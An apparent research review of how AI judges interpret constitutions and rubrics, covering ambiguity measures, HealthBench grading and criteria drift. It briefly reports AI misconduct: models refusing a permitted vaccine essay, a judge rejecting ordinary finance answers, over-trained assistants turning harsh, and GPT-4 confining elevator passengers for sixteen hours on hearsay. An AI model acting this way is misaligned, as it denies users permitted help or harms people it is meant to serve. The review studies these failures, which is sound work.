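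Human raters found the result less harmful than models trained on human labels of harm. But in the final step, the assistant learns from the written principles only indirectly, through the preference model. That model has learned from the feedback model's interpretations of the principles, and long training can exaggerate those interpretations. Some over-trained versions became too harsh or told users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for" whatever the question. Bai and colleagues kept the same feedback model but reworded some principles to discourage accusatory answers, which seemed to help.

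*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (Liao, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) counts two official, up-to-date constitutions that the public can read: OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Training methods based on such rules still typically have a model judge answers against individual rules, then combine the verdicts into a reward. Companies also use models to grade finished products. For example, OpenAI has described a model that scores ChatGPT's answers for political bias, using a rubric that covers personal political expression and one-sided coverage.

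### Two sources of ambiguity

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) compares this process to a legal system. Writing the principles corresponds to legislation, judging answers to the work of a court, and training to enforcement. Ambiguity can arise when a rule is vague or conflicts with another rule, or when a judge applies even a well-written rule to a case nobody foresaw. Legislatures can amend an unclear law and higher courts can overrule a judge's reading, but Constitutional AI has no comparable safeguards.

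Their example puts GPT-4 in charge of an elevator under Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. A robot may not injure people or let them come to harm through inaction. It must obey people unless this conflicts with the first law, and it must protect itself unless this conflicts with the other two. Earlier passengers have told GPT-4 that a deadly virus has put the city under lockdown. A couple who seem unaware of this get in and insist on going to the lobby.

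GPT-4 answered that confining the couple might count as harm but that the virus was worse, so it closed the doors and did not move. Sixteen hours later, with one passenger crying, it still kept the doors shut but suggested alerting the building's management. According to the paper's main text, GPT-4 eventually let them out, but the printed dialogue ends before that.

"Harm" can mean infection or imprisonment, and the laws include no rule for weighing one against the other. But GPT-4 also relied on hearsay and barely changed its assessment as the hours passed. A careful reader would probably conclude that the first law forbids holding two people for 16 hours on such evidence, so this looks at least partly like a failure of interpretation.

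### Measuring disagreement between interpreters

He and colleagues treat a rule as ambiguous in a given case if reasonable interpreters reach different verdicts on it. They measure this with *entropy*:

H = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

P(y) is the share of interpreters who give verdict y. As with the answers in the GATE study, entropy is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 for an even split between yes and no. If four of five interpreters say an answer complies and one says it doesn't, the entropy is −(0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2) = 0.72. A three-to-two split gives 0.97.

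One panel of five open models judged whether answers in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, complied with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's 2023 constitution. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. The most disputed rule required answers to "clearly recognize" a right to equality and fair treatment. The panel split on it in 94% of conversations, with an average entropy of 0.81, which implies that more than half of the splits were three to two.

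The rule may be clearer than these figures suggest. Most conversations have nothing to do with equality, and it isn't clear whether a pasta recipe that doesn't mention equality breaks the rule. Anthropic's original principles were instructions for choosing between two answers, so a feedback model could rate two recipes as equally good. He and his colleagues turned them into requirements that a single answer either meets or doesn't, which may have created some of the disagreement.

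In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) account for a policy's silence on a case by asking each rater both whether the policy permits the case and whether it prohibits it. A rater who answers no to both gets a score of 0.5, halfway between prohibited (0) and permitted (1). If x̄ is the average score, disagreement is 4x̄(1 − x̄), which also runs from 0 to 1.

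This measure of disagreement can be split into each rater's uncertainty about what the policy implies and conflict between raters. If every rater scores a case 0.5, disagreement is 1 and comes entirely from uncertainty. If half score it 0 and half score it 1, disagreement is also 1 but comes entirely from conflict. Forced yes-or-no votes could look the same in both situations, although the policy's author may need to add a missing case in the first and choose between rival readings in the second.

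### Prescribing a way to read the rule

One of He and colleagues' remedies is to keep the rule unchanged and tell every judge how to read it. They adapted 12 methods of interpretation from American law. Under "narrow", the judge keeps to the ordinary meaning of the words. Under "broad", it follows the rule's purpose, and under "negative implication", it treats anything missing from a list as deliberately left out. The five models then applied the five most disputed rules to 5,000 WildChat conversations.

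| Rule, shortened | Entropy with no method | Lowest with any method | Highest with any method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Minimize assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

The best method for each rule clearly reduced disagreement, but that method varied from rule to rule. "Negative implication" worked best for equality and human control but had no effect on disagreement about caution. A company would need to choose a method for each rule without knowing which would score best. Some methods also created disagreement over answers that the judges had agreed on. For the rule about humanity's benefit, only one of the 12 methods removed more disagreement than it introduced.

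Considerable disagreement remained even with the best methods, perhaps because the models applied them differently. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) cites an earlier account of this problem by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who argued that rules of interpretation can reduce uncertainty but not remove it, because they too are written in general terms and need interpreting.

Even with no method given for interpreting a rule, all five models tended to favor the broad reading when the broad and narrow readings led to opposite verdicts. The strength of this tendency varied with the rule.

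### Rewriting the rule

The other remedy is to change the text. Here the panel was a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, which judged each answer 12 times, using a different method each time. A smaller model proposed new wordings. In one version, the researchers gave the smaller model difficult examples and kept the wording that produced the least disagreement. In the other, they used reinforcement learning to train it to reduce disagreement while staying close to the original text.

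| Original rule, shortened | Rewritten rule, shortened | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect privacy, property and other rights | Do not infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought and expression | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |
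| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce those risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

These are the best rewrites that passed a check by human annotators, and the entropies are averages over the same 5,000 conversations. The first three rewrites turn a duty into a prohibition, which settles how to judge answers that don't mention the rule's subject. For example, a pasta recipe neither opposes nor promotes torture, so every method now gives it the same verdict. However, an answer that describes torture without condemning it might break the original rule but satisfy the new one.

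Low entropy doesn't make the verdicts correct. A rule that every answer passes, such as "use words", would have no entropy at all.

The rewrites may also fail to make different models agree, since the tests used 12 readings by one model. Of all 56 rules, the equality rule caused the most disagreement among the five models but the least when Qwen2.5-32B applied different methods, with an entropy of no more than 0.03. Qwen2.5-32B apparently read the rule one way whatever method it received, while other models read it another way.

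### One rule at a time or the whole list

He and colleagues tested rules one at a time, but the Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution each contain many rules. Liao and colleagues gave six judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, a simplified version of the Model Spec with 57 rules. Each judge assessed 500 conversations twice, once with the full list of rules in one request and once with a separate request for each rule.

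The judges found fewer violations when given the full list of rules than when given one rule at a time. Depending on the model, verdicts shifted significantly on 65% to 79% of the rules, almost always in that direction. In one conversation, a chatbot said that melatonin was generally safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke the rule against regulated advice when given only that rule, but found no violation when given all 57.

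Liao and colleagues call a judge inconsistent if its verdict on the full list of rules differs from the one implied by its verdicts on each rule separately, where violating any one rule counts as violating the list. Inconsistency rose from 10–30% of conversations with two rules to 40–80% with all 57. Even a small shift per rule could have this effect. For example, if a judge flags an extra 1% of answers whenever it sees a rule alone, and those extra flags are independent across rules, then 1 − 0.99⁵⁷ = 44% of answers will get at least one extra flag.

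It is harder to determine which verdict is right. Lawyers also read a provision in light of the text around it, so the lenient reading could be the better one for a rule such as "be warm". Leniency is more worrying for safety-critical rules, such as the one that prohibits a model from pursuing objectives other than those it was given, and all the judges became more lenient on that rule too. Training the judge and rewriting the rules each reduced the inconsistency, so Liao and colleagues attribute it to both the judge and the rules. A company that trains on separate verdicts may be enforcing its constitution more strictly than a judge who read the whole document would.

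### Using disagreement to find gaps

Disagreement between models can also help writers find the passages of their written principles that need work. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), researchers generated more than 410,000 requests that set two values against each other, such as following a user's instructions and being honest about business risks. Twelve models answered the requests, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favored each value. The spread of the scores showed how much the models disagreed.

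The researchers then had three judges, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, check the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. By majority vote, the judges found problems with all five answers for 1.1% of randomly chosen requests, compared with 5.1% of requests on which the OpenAI models strongly disagreed. When five very different answers all fail, there may be no answer that satisfies the Model Spec. In some cases, helping broke a safety rule and refusing broke the rule to assume good intentions. But the models may also make more mistakes on harder requests.

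The judges also disagreed with one another. Pairs of judges gave the same verdict on 68–77% of answers, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.42. In one case, a user asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the chatbot supplied it. o3 rated the answer acceptable because the curriculum contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet rated it a violation of the requirement to be factual because it left out established science. Zhang and colleagues checked such disagreements and attributed most to different readings of the document rather than oversight.

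The judges accepted all five answers to 17.9% of the requests that divided the OpenAI models. When a user asked for help building self-defense tools, for example, every model refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested safer alternatives. Zhang and colleagues see this as a lack of detail in the specification, but its writers may equally have meant to leave the models that freedom.

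Looking for disagreement between models misses errors that they all share. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Model Spec directs them to present views from across the spectrum of opinion. The judges found that the refusals broke the specification. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) describes the same problem in software testing, where disagreement between models is a good reason to look more closely but agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

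### Terms left open on purpose

All of this work treats disagreement as a problem to fix or a sign of one. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) argue in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that disagreement is sometimes a correct response to the text. Reasonable people disagree about what benefits humanity, so the judges who split over that rule in 85% of cases had to make a moral choice to apply it. A model that picks one meaning without saying so settles a question that the rule's writers had left open, and its verdict looks like a routine application of the rule. Gur-Arieh and colleagues would be more concerned if all the judges agreed, because nobody would notice the choice.

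Terms in written principles can be open to interpretation in two ways. An *ambiguous* term has several separate meanings, as "harmful" can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. A *vague* term has one meaning with no sharp boundary, as "tall" does, because no exact height makes a person tall. Stating that "harmful" covers only physical harm removes the ambiguity, but a judge must still decide whether a small bruise counts. A more detailed rubric may therefore still leave many borderline cases.

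Rule writers may leave a term open so that the rule can adapt to situations they can't foresee, or so that people with different views can all support it. Dong and colleagues tested the second reason with public consultations on ride-hailing in Taiwan and climate policy in Austria, and found that more ambiguous proposals did not win broader support from opposing groups. In discussion groups in Britain, ambiguity reduced strong agreement without winning over opponents.

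These results are suggestive at best, because models simulated the raters who determined how ambiguous each proposal was. On 20 university speech policies that real people also rated, the simulated and human ambiguity scores had a rank correlation of only 0.48. The study also doesn't address the value of flexibility.

In practice, training requires choosing some interpretation of the written principles. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer, and an assistant asked for an essay has to either write it or refuse. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models must often choose one interpretation to be useful, and object mainly when nobody can see or challenge the choice.

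The score can reflect uncertainty, though. Bai and colleagues got much better results when they trained on the feedback model's probabilities than when they converted each one into a definite choice. Training on probabilities gives a 55–45 split between two answers less influence than a 95–5 split. But this preserves the uncertainty only in the training data, and users still see a single answer.

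Companies can also send disputed cases back to people. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content moderation system that judges each post against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system refers the post to the people who write the policy. They can clarify the text or decide that such cases should remain a matter of judgment. If they want no particular verdict, there is no reference answer, so disagreement between judges is neither a specification failure nor an interpretation failure.

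### Whether agreement makes a reading more faithful

A good rewrite of a rule should help judges agree with each other and with the meaning its authors intended, if they had a particular one in mind. He and colleagues had seven people compare the rewritten rules with the originals. Most of the rewrites produced by reinforcement learning passed. When the model had only received difficult examples, a majority of the annotators accepted just one rewrite out of five. That model had turned the rule about long-term risks to humanity into a requirement that every answer include an original song or rhyme promoting good behavior. Judges may well agree on whether an answer contains a song, but their agreement wouldn't reflect what the original rule meant.

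Checking the wording can catch a change this obvious. Subtler changes would show up only if the people who wrote the principles judged a set of test cases themselves, and they were not asked to do so in any of these studies.

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) comes closest because it starts with people's decisions. The researchers took three datasets in which the better of two chatbot answers was already marked and had models write principles to explain the choices. They then used the principles to predict further choices in two ways. In one, a judge read the whole list and picked an answer. In the other, a model applied each principle separately and the answer with the most votes won. The researchers repeated the test after rewriting principles that had worked only some of the time.

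| | Original principles | Rewritten principles |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between the two methods | 73.4% | 78.4% |
| Accuracy of the judge | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Accuracy of the vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |

Rewriting brought the two methods five points closer together, mostly by making the simpler one, the vote, more accurate. The judge improved by only one point, which is within the margin of error. The next section describes an experiment in which judges came to agree more with each other but not with people.

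Some of the remaining disagreement does not come from the principles. Different models applying the same original principle agreed on the better answer 73% of the time, but a model agreed with itself only 80.5% of the time. People's choices are also noisy, which limits how accurate any reading can be. Still, after rewriting, the judge and the vote agreed on 78% of the choices, while each matched the dataset's preferred answer only about 65% of the time.

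## Scoring answers against a rubric

An expert can write a rubric for a single question and decide how much each criterion is worth, whereas a constitution has to cover every conversation a model might have. A rubric therefore leaves a judge less to work out. Even so, judges often disagree with experts about whether an answer meets a criterion, and experts often disagree with each other.

### From criteria to a score

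HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 conversations about health, each with a rubric that physicians wrote for it. Each criterion describes something an answer should contain or a mistake it should avoid, and is worth between −10 and +10 points. A model then marks each criterion as met or not met. As Hisada, Orimo and colleagues explain in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), the score for one answer is:

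score = total points of the criteria met / total of the positive points available

Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, give an example from their company's medical assistant. A user is treating a hemophilia patient with a joint bleed that won't stop. The patient has received the missing clotting factor, but their blood pressure is still falling. The assistant recommends fluids and more clotting factor, but doesn't tell the user to call for help.

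| Criterion | Points | Met? | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Recommends clotting factor and gives a specific dose | +8 | No | 0 |

The answer earns −3 of a possible 25 points, or −0.12. Ravichandran and colleagues raise any negative score to zero. Hisada and colleagues describe a version that does this only after averaging over all conversations, so a dangerous answer can pull down a model's average.

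The first two criteria both concern emergency help, so an answer that leaves it out loses 20 points. The assistant would have scored 17/25 (0.68) if it had opened by telling the user to call for help, or 7/25 (0.28) if it had given that advice in its last line instead.

A single verdict can also change the score considerably. The assistant discussed adjusting the dose but gave no figure. If a judge accepted this as a specific dose, the score would rise from −0.12 to 0.20. That would be an interpretation failure, because the criterion clearly requires a specific dose. But if the physician who wrote the criterion would have been satisfied with advice on adjusting the dose, the criterion is badly worded, and the strict verdict results from a specification failure.

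### Agreement with physicians

To test its judge, OpenAI collected 60,896 verdicts from physicians on 29,511 cases, each pairing an answer with one criterion. According to Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, GPT-4.1 reached a *macro F1* of 0.709 against these verdicts. For the verdict "met", F1 is:

F1 = 2 × both / (2 × both + judge only + physician only)

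"Both" is the number of cases that the judge and the physician both marked as met, and the other two terms count the cases that only one of them marked as met. Macro F1 is the average of this value and the same measure for "not met". The physicians marked 77% of cases as met, so a judge that marked everything as met would agree with them 77% of the time. Its F1 would be 0.87 for "met" but 0 for "not met", so its macro F1 would be 0.435.

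GPT-4.1 scores well above that baseline and agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with one another. Macro F1 between physicians ranges from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the conversation's theme. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the test on a sample of 3,000 answers and found almost the same result for GPT-4.1, 0.707.

The test covers only 34 criteria that many conversations share. When *Does the Citation Matter?* used HealthBench to grade 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews, 85% of the criteria applied to just one conversation. Single-conversation criteria such as "mentions giving fluids" are probably easier to judge than the shared ones, so agreement on a typical rubric may be higher than 0.709.

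Other studies report similar results. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, GPT-5.1 reached a macro F1 of 0.779 against one group of physicians and 0.738 against another. Hisada and colleagues found that two Japanese physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 verdicts, with a kappa of 0.51.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared newer judges' verdicts with the majority verdict of HealthBench's physicians. GPT-5.6 Luna matched the majority 70.4% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 79.6%. A judge that always answered "met" might do about as well, unless the paper's sample was more balanced than the full set.

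### Why physicians disagree

The physicians disagreed on the verdict in 22.5% of the HealthBench cases. Nearly every case had exactly two physicians, so when they disagreed, any judge had to contradict one of them. Even a perfect judge could therefore match only about 89% of the individual verdicts.

Borgohain and Mariathas found little sign that physicians' disagreements were concentrated on certain criteria, as would be expected if vague criteria were the main cause. Differences between criteria explained 15.8% of the variation in whether physicians marked a criterion as met, but only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether they disagreed. All 34 criteria could still be about equally vague. Differences in how strict the physicians were explained just 2.4% of the variation in verdicts.

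Missing information made a clearer difference. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% of cases with no such uncertainty. They disagreed in 13.4% of cases where the only uncertainty was that medicine has no agreed answer. Some of the disagreements over missing information are specification failures, because a criterion could tell graders what to assume when a fact is missing. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

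Much of the rest could come from individual physicians grading inconsistently. No physician graded the same case twice, so HealthBench doesn't measure how often physicians would repeat their own grades. Borgohain and Mariathas cite an earlier study in which pathologists rereading the same breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis of atypia, a borderline finding, only 53% of the time.

### Criteria that don't fit and criteria that judges misread

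Hisada and colleagues found a fairly clear specification failure when they adapted 79 HealthBench conversations for Japan. The original criteria are based on foreign emergency numbers, drugs and guidelines, and translating them doesn't change that. A judge that applies the translated criteria correctly may therefore mark down good advice for a Japanese patient.

Researchers had the same judge grade answers with a translated rubric and with one that physicians had adapted. Among the criteria whose text had changed, 17.7% of verdicts were different. When the judge regraded the same answers, 7.3% changed. The ranking of the 18 models stayed much the same, so a company looking only at the rankings could easily miss the changed verdicts.

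Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues tested for the opposite failure in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). They took 1,000 HealthBench conversations with answers and had a model reverse the meaning of the criteria. The judge's verdict should have reversed too, but it did so in only 16.8% of pairs with Gemma as the judge and 32.2% with Llama. Since only the criterion had changed, this looks like an interpretation failure.

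The true failure rate may be lower than these figures, because some reversed criteria may not require the opposite verdict. For example, an answer that doesn't mention rest fails both "advises rest" and "advises against rest". A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and the researchers only spot-checked them.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, describe a misreading that is easier to verify. One HealthBench criterion fails any answer that asks the user for more information. In a made-up test, the user had already provided everything needed, but the answer only asked questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the answer should fail, then marked the criterion as met. It apparently took "met" to mean that the answer had done what the criterion prohibits.

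The judge's instructions can also affect its accuracy. A panel of five judges reached a macro F1 of 0.619 with HealthBench's official grading prompt and 0.681 when prompted only for a verdict. Both scores were measured against the same physicians' verdicts, so the official prompt seems to have made the judges worse at applying the criteria.

### Criteria that change during grading

People writing a rubric often don't know all their criteria until they have seen some answers. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) called this *criteria drift* in *Who Validates the Validators?*. They watched nine professionals who build products with language models use EvalGen, a tool for setting up automatic graders.

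The professionals had to assess a model that picked out names of people, companies and other entities from tweets. GPT-4 suggested criteria, which the professionals could edit, and wrote several candidate graders for each one, either as code or as instructions for a judge. While they waited, the professionals marked answers as good or bad, and EvalGen selected the graders that best matched their marks.

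Participants changed their criteria in two ways. Sometimes they saw a new kind of mistake and wanted to add a criterion for it. At other times, they changed what an existing criterion meant. For example, two participants initially rejected any answer containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing more answers, they wanted to require only that most of the entities were proper nouns.

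A judge that applied the original wording would now reject answers that these participants accept. This is a specification failure, though the wording was accurate when they wrote it. Their earlier marks are also out of date, so if the judge were checked against them, it would look accurate because it applies a rule the participants have abandoned.

The same words also meant different things to different people. All nine participants had a criterion against hashtags. One wanted the model to ignore "#Nike" completely, while another wanted it to extract "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same code, which only checked for the symbol, so it worked for the second person but not the first. Marking more answers couldn't help, because every candidate grader was based on the same reading of the criterion.

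Grading some answers before choosing criteria helped, but people's criteria still kept changing. Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, because the criteria depended on the answers people saw. A new model will make different mistakes, and people may need new criteria for them.

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, tested this with nutrition and mathematics teaching. Experts, ordinary users and five language models each wrote criteria after reading a prompt, then revised them after seeing an answer. The criteria drifted again, and the three groups' criteria became more alike because all three drew on features of the answer they had just seen.

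That similarity could be a warning sign. People may be discovering what they wanted all along, or they may be lowering their standards to suit what the model produces. The risk seems greater when models write the criteria. In this study, experts added criteria in response to errors and ordinary users added them in response to gaps, but the models did neither. Criteria that a model bases on a flawed answer could therefore reward that answer's flaws.

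*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) is an ethnographic study of a chatbot project. The experts on the project made their criteria more descriptive as they reviewed them. They also saw where they disagreed with the judge model when its scores were shown next to the chatbot's answers. The developers then adjusted the judge's prompt until its rankings were closer to the experts' and their own.

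*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a method that automatically adds criteria to a rubric during training as a model's answers reveal new weaknesses. One added criterion penalized listing too many details, which a model might otherwise do to satisfy as many criteria as possible. Such additions can close gaps, but someone still has to check that the rubric's author would agree with them.

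### Rewriting the clauses that judges dispute

As with constitutional rules, a company could use disagreement among judges to find unclear clauses in a rubric and have a model rewrite them, without the expense of asking people. Han and Kim tested whether such rewriting also brings judges' scores closer to people's.

They used three datasets with existing human ratings: news summaries from SummEval, HealthBench answers, and replies from a dialogue dataset called USR Topical-Chat. The five judges were three Claude models, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The experiment had four main steps:

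1. A model split each rubric into separate clauses. HealthBench's 34 shared criteria stayed as they were.
2. The judges applied every clause to a fifth of the items. For each clause, the researchers counted how many of the ten possible pairs of judges disagreed.
3. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote the most disputed clauses, up to half of each rubric and never more than five. It could see the items that had divided the judges and the reasons they gave. Where possible, the researchers also attached examples of clear passes and failures.
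4. The judges scored the remaining items with the original rubric and with the rewritten one.

Any rewriting might help, especially if it adds examples, so as a control, Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote other clauses in the same way. Each version had 23 changed clauses, and the researchers did not use human ratings to choose or rewrite any of them.

| Dataset | Agreement among judges, compared with original rubric | Agreement among judges, compared with control | Agreement with people, compared with original rubric |
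|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | +0.069 | +0.074 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench answers | −0.012 | +0.003 | −0.023 |
| Dialogue replies | +0.027 | +0.007 | +0.005 |

The first two columns show changes in Krippendorff's alpha. Only the two gains on news summaries met the standard Han and Kim set in advance, a rise of at least 0.05 that was clearly distinguishable from zero. Alpha rose from 0.577 to 0.646, still just below the usual threshold for even tentative conclusions.

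None of the changes in the last column is statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. For summaries, this column uses *Kendall's tau*, which is roughly the share of pairs that the judges and experts put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −0.037 to +0.021, so the study could have missed a small effect in either direction.

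The HealthBench result is weak evidence either way. The researchers rewrote only five of the 34 criteria, and these applied to 15% of the cases. If agreement had improved on those cases by as much as it did on the summaries, the overall change would have been only about 0.01.

### When disagreement marks unclear wording

The summary results support part of the idea that disagreement marks unclear wording. Rewriting the disputed clauses made judges agree more, while rewriting other clauses barely helped. The disputes therefore seem to have shown where judges read the rubric differently, but they did not show which reading was right.

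Suppose a clause says a summary should cover "the important points". Three judges take this to mean the points the article emphasizes, and two take it to mean the points that matter most to a reader. A model rewrites the clause to specify the first meaning, and all five judges now agree. But if the experts had used the second meaning, all five are now wrong.

Han and Kim compared the experts' ratings with the average of the five judges' scores. When judges are split between two readings, that average falls in between. Rewriting a clause so that the judges agree moves the average closer to the experts' ratings only if the judges settle on the experts' reading. Across many clauses, some rewrites would help and others would hurt, which could explain why the overall change was close to zero.

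If the rubric had already made the experts' meaning clear and the judges had overlooked it, clearer wording should have brought the judges closer to the experts. The result fits better with a rubric that didn't specify what the experts meant, which no model could fix from the text alone. But errors in the experts' ratings could also have hidden an improvement.

On all three datasets, agreement with people was slightly lower after rewriting the disputed clauses than after rewriting the control clauses, though each difference could be due to chance. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear clauses, then using a small set of human ratings or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

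### Judges that agree with each other more than with people

In the previous experiment, rewriting a rubric increased agreement among judges. Judges may also agree for reasons unrelated to a rubric's wording. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges with three human raters on 1,182 questions and answers in eight Indian languages. The figures are correlations between the scores of two judges, a judge and a person, or two people.

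| What was scored | Two judges | A judge and a person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 |

Mukherjee and colleagues count the first two rubrics as subjective. On these, two judges agree about as well as two people do, but a judge and a person agree much less. Most of that difference disappears for task quality, which depends on requirements that a rater can check.

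Comparing a judge with the average of several people can hide the fact that it agrees with individual people less than they agree with one another. On task quality, a judge's correlation with a single person is 0.418, while people's correlation with one another is 0.474. But the judge's correlation with the average of all three people is 0.519, which would make it look better than the people. The average is easier to match because it evens out each person's quirks.

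Rao and Callison-Burch found the same general pattern in all seven of their datasets with graded scales, which included essays, chatbot answers and dialogues. They measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalizes small differences less than large ones. Agreement ranged from 0.38 to 0.70 between judges, and from 0.18 to 0.53 between judges and the human ratings.

The judges also made the same mistakes. Three were language models, and the fourth was Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without written reasoning. When Jev was most confident but wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, whereas independent errors would have matched about 50.3% of the time. The earlier finding that leading models' errors are correlated therefore seems to extend to judges built in different ways.

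On six of the seven datasets, all four judges gave lower scores on average than people did. It is not clear which kind of failure this is. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters may have followed unwritten conventions. The judges also worked from Rao and Callison-Burch's own versions of the rubrics, while the raters had used each dataset's original instructions. If those versions left something out, the judges were missing information and the failure was one of specification.

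The judges fell furthest short of human raters on essays by people learning English. Their agreement with the human ratings was 0.18, while an individual rater's agreement with the other raters was 0.50. The raters may have made allowances for learners' mistakes that the written scale didn't mention. But the judges may also all tend to focus on small errors, which could produce the same result even with an adequate rubric. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could add the suspected allowance to the rubric and see whether the judges' scores rise.

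Mukherjee and colleagues' results don't settle the question either. Judges might do better on task quality because its rubric contains more of what they need, or because checking requirements is easier than assessing how natural a sentence sounds in Tamil.

In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, six LLM judges disagreed about whether a chatbot's answers were "safe". Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected most answers in areas such as finance on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice, while the other five judges were much more accepting. "Safe" could mean that the advice itself is safe or that it is safe for a chatbot to give such advice at all. This looks like a specification failure, but without human ratings nobody can tell which meaning was intended.

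### A gap in the Thai bar exam's grading rules

In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar exam. All had the question, a model answer and the official grading regulation. The study traced one disagreement to a specific gap in the rules.

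Under the regulation, the score depends on both whether the final answer is correct and how good the reasoning is. A correct answer with unusable reasoning earns 0 or 1 point out of 10, while one with good reasoning earns 7 or 8. But the regulation has no rule for a correct answer that doesn't cite the section of law that decides the case.

Three of the essays had this fault. One examiner treated the reasoning as unusable and gave them 1, 1 and 2 points. The other two examiners gave them between 6 and 8. Of the 26 models, 22 gave the three essays an average of 5 or more, and none matched the strict examiner. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest, with an average of 2.33.

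Every model gave written reasons for its scores. The three that the researchers examined most closely, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, all identified the missing section in each of these essays. They had read the essays correctly but had no rule for how much the omission should lower the score. This is a specification failure, and the strict examiner's score fits the regulation as well as the others' do.

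On all 15 essays, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.36 for the examiners and 0.77 for these three models. Without the three disputed essays, it was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the models. Nearly all of the difference between the two groups therefore comes from a point that the regulation leaves open, which most of the models settled in roughly the same way. The first pair of figures alone might make models seem much more reliable as graders than examiners.

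Choosing a judge by how well it agrees with the examiners as a group would reinforce this, because the lenient examiners outnumber the strict one and a lenient judge would be favored. The study had only three such essays and one strict examiner, so it can't show how often models overlook minority views elsewhere. An exam board could resolve this case by deciding how many marks to deduct for the omission and adding that to the regulation.

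### A stricter rule for research plans

A developer's instructions for applying a rubric can also make a judge strict. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to write research plans. Another model extracted research goals from published papers, along with ten criteria for a good plan. A copy of the model from before this training judged the plans, and the share of criteria met became part of the reward.

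This judge checks whether a plan meets a criterion and whether the relevant part of the plan follows seven general guidelines, such as being specific, having no overlooked flaws and using money and effort efficiently. If it finds even one violation, the criterion counts as not met.

Such a rule can make a judge much stricter than an expert who checks only whether the plan covers the point. If the judge finds a violation of each of the seven guidelines 10% of the time, independently of the others, then only 0.9⁷, or 48%, of the points that a plan covers would count as met.

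Experts in machine learning approved 84% of the criteria, so most of the rubric seems to have been sound. If an expert thinks that a plan meets one of these approved criteria and the judge disagrees, the verdict alone doesn't show why. The judge may have identified a flaw that isn't there, which would be an interpretation failure. Or it may have correctly applied a guideline that the expert considers irrelevant. That is a specification failure if the guidelines count as part of the statement, but an interpretation failure if they are only the developer's instructions for applying the experts' criteria.

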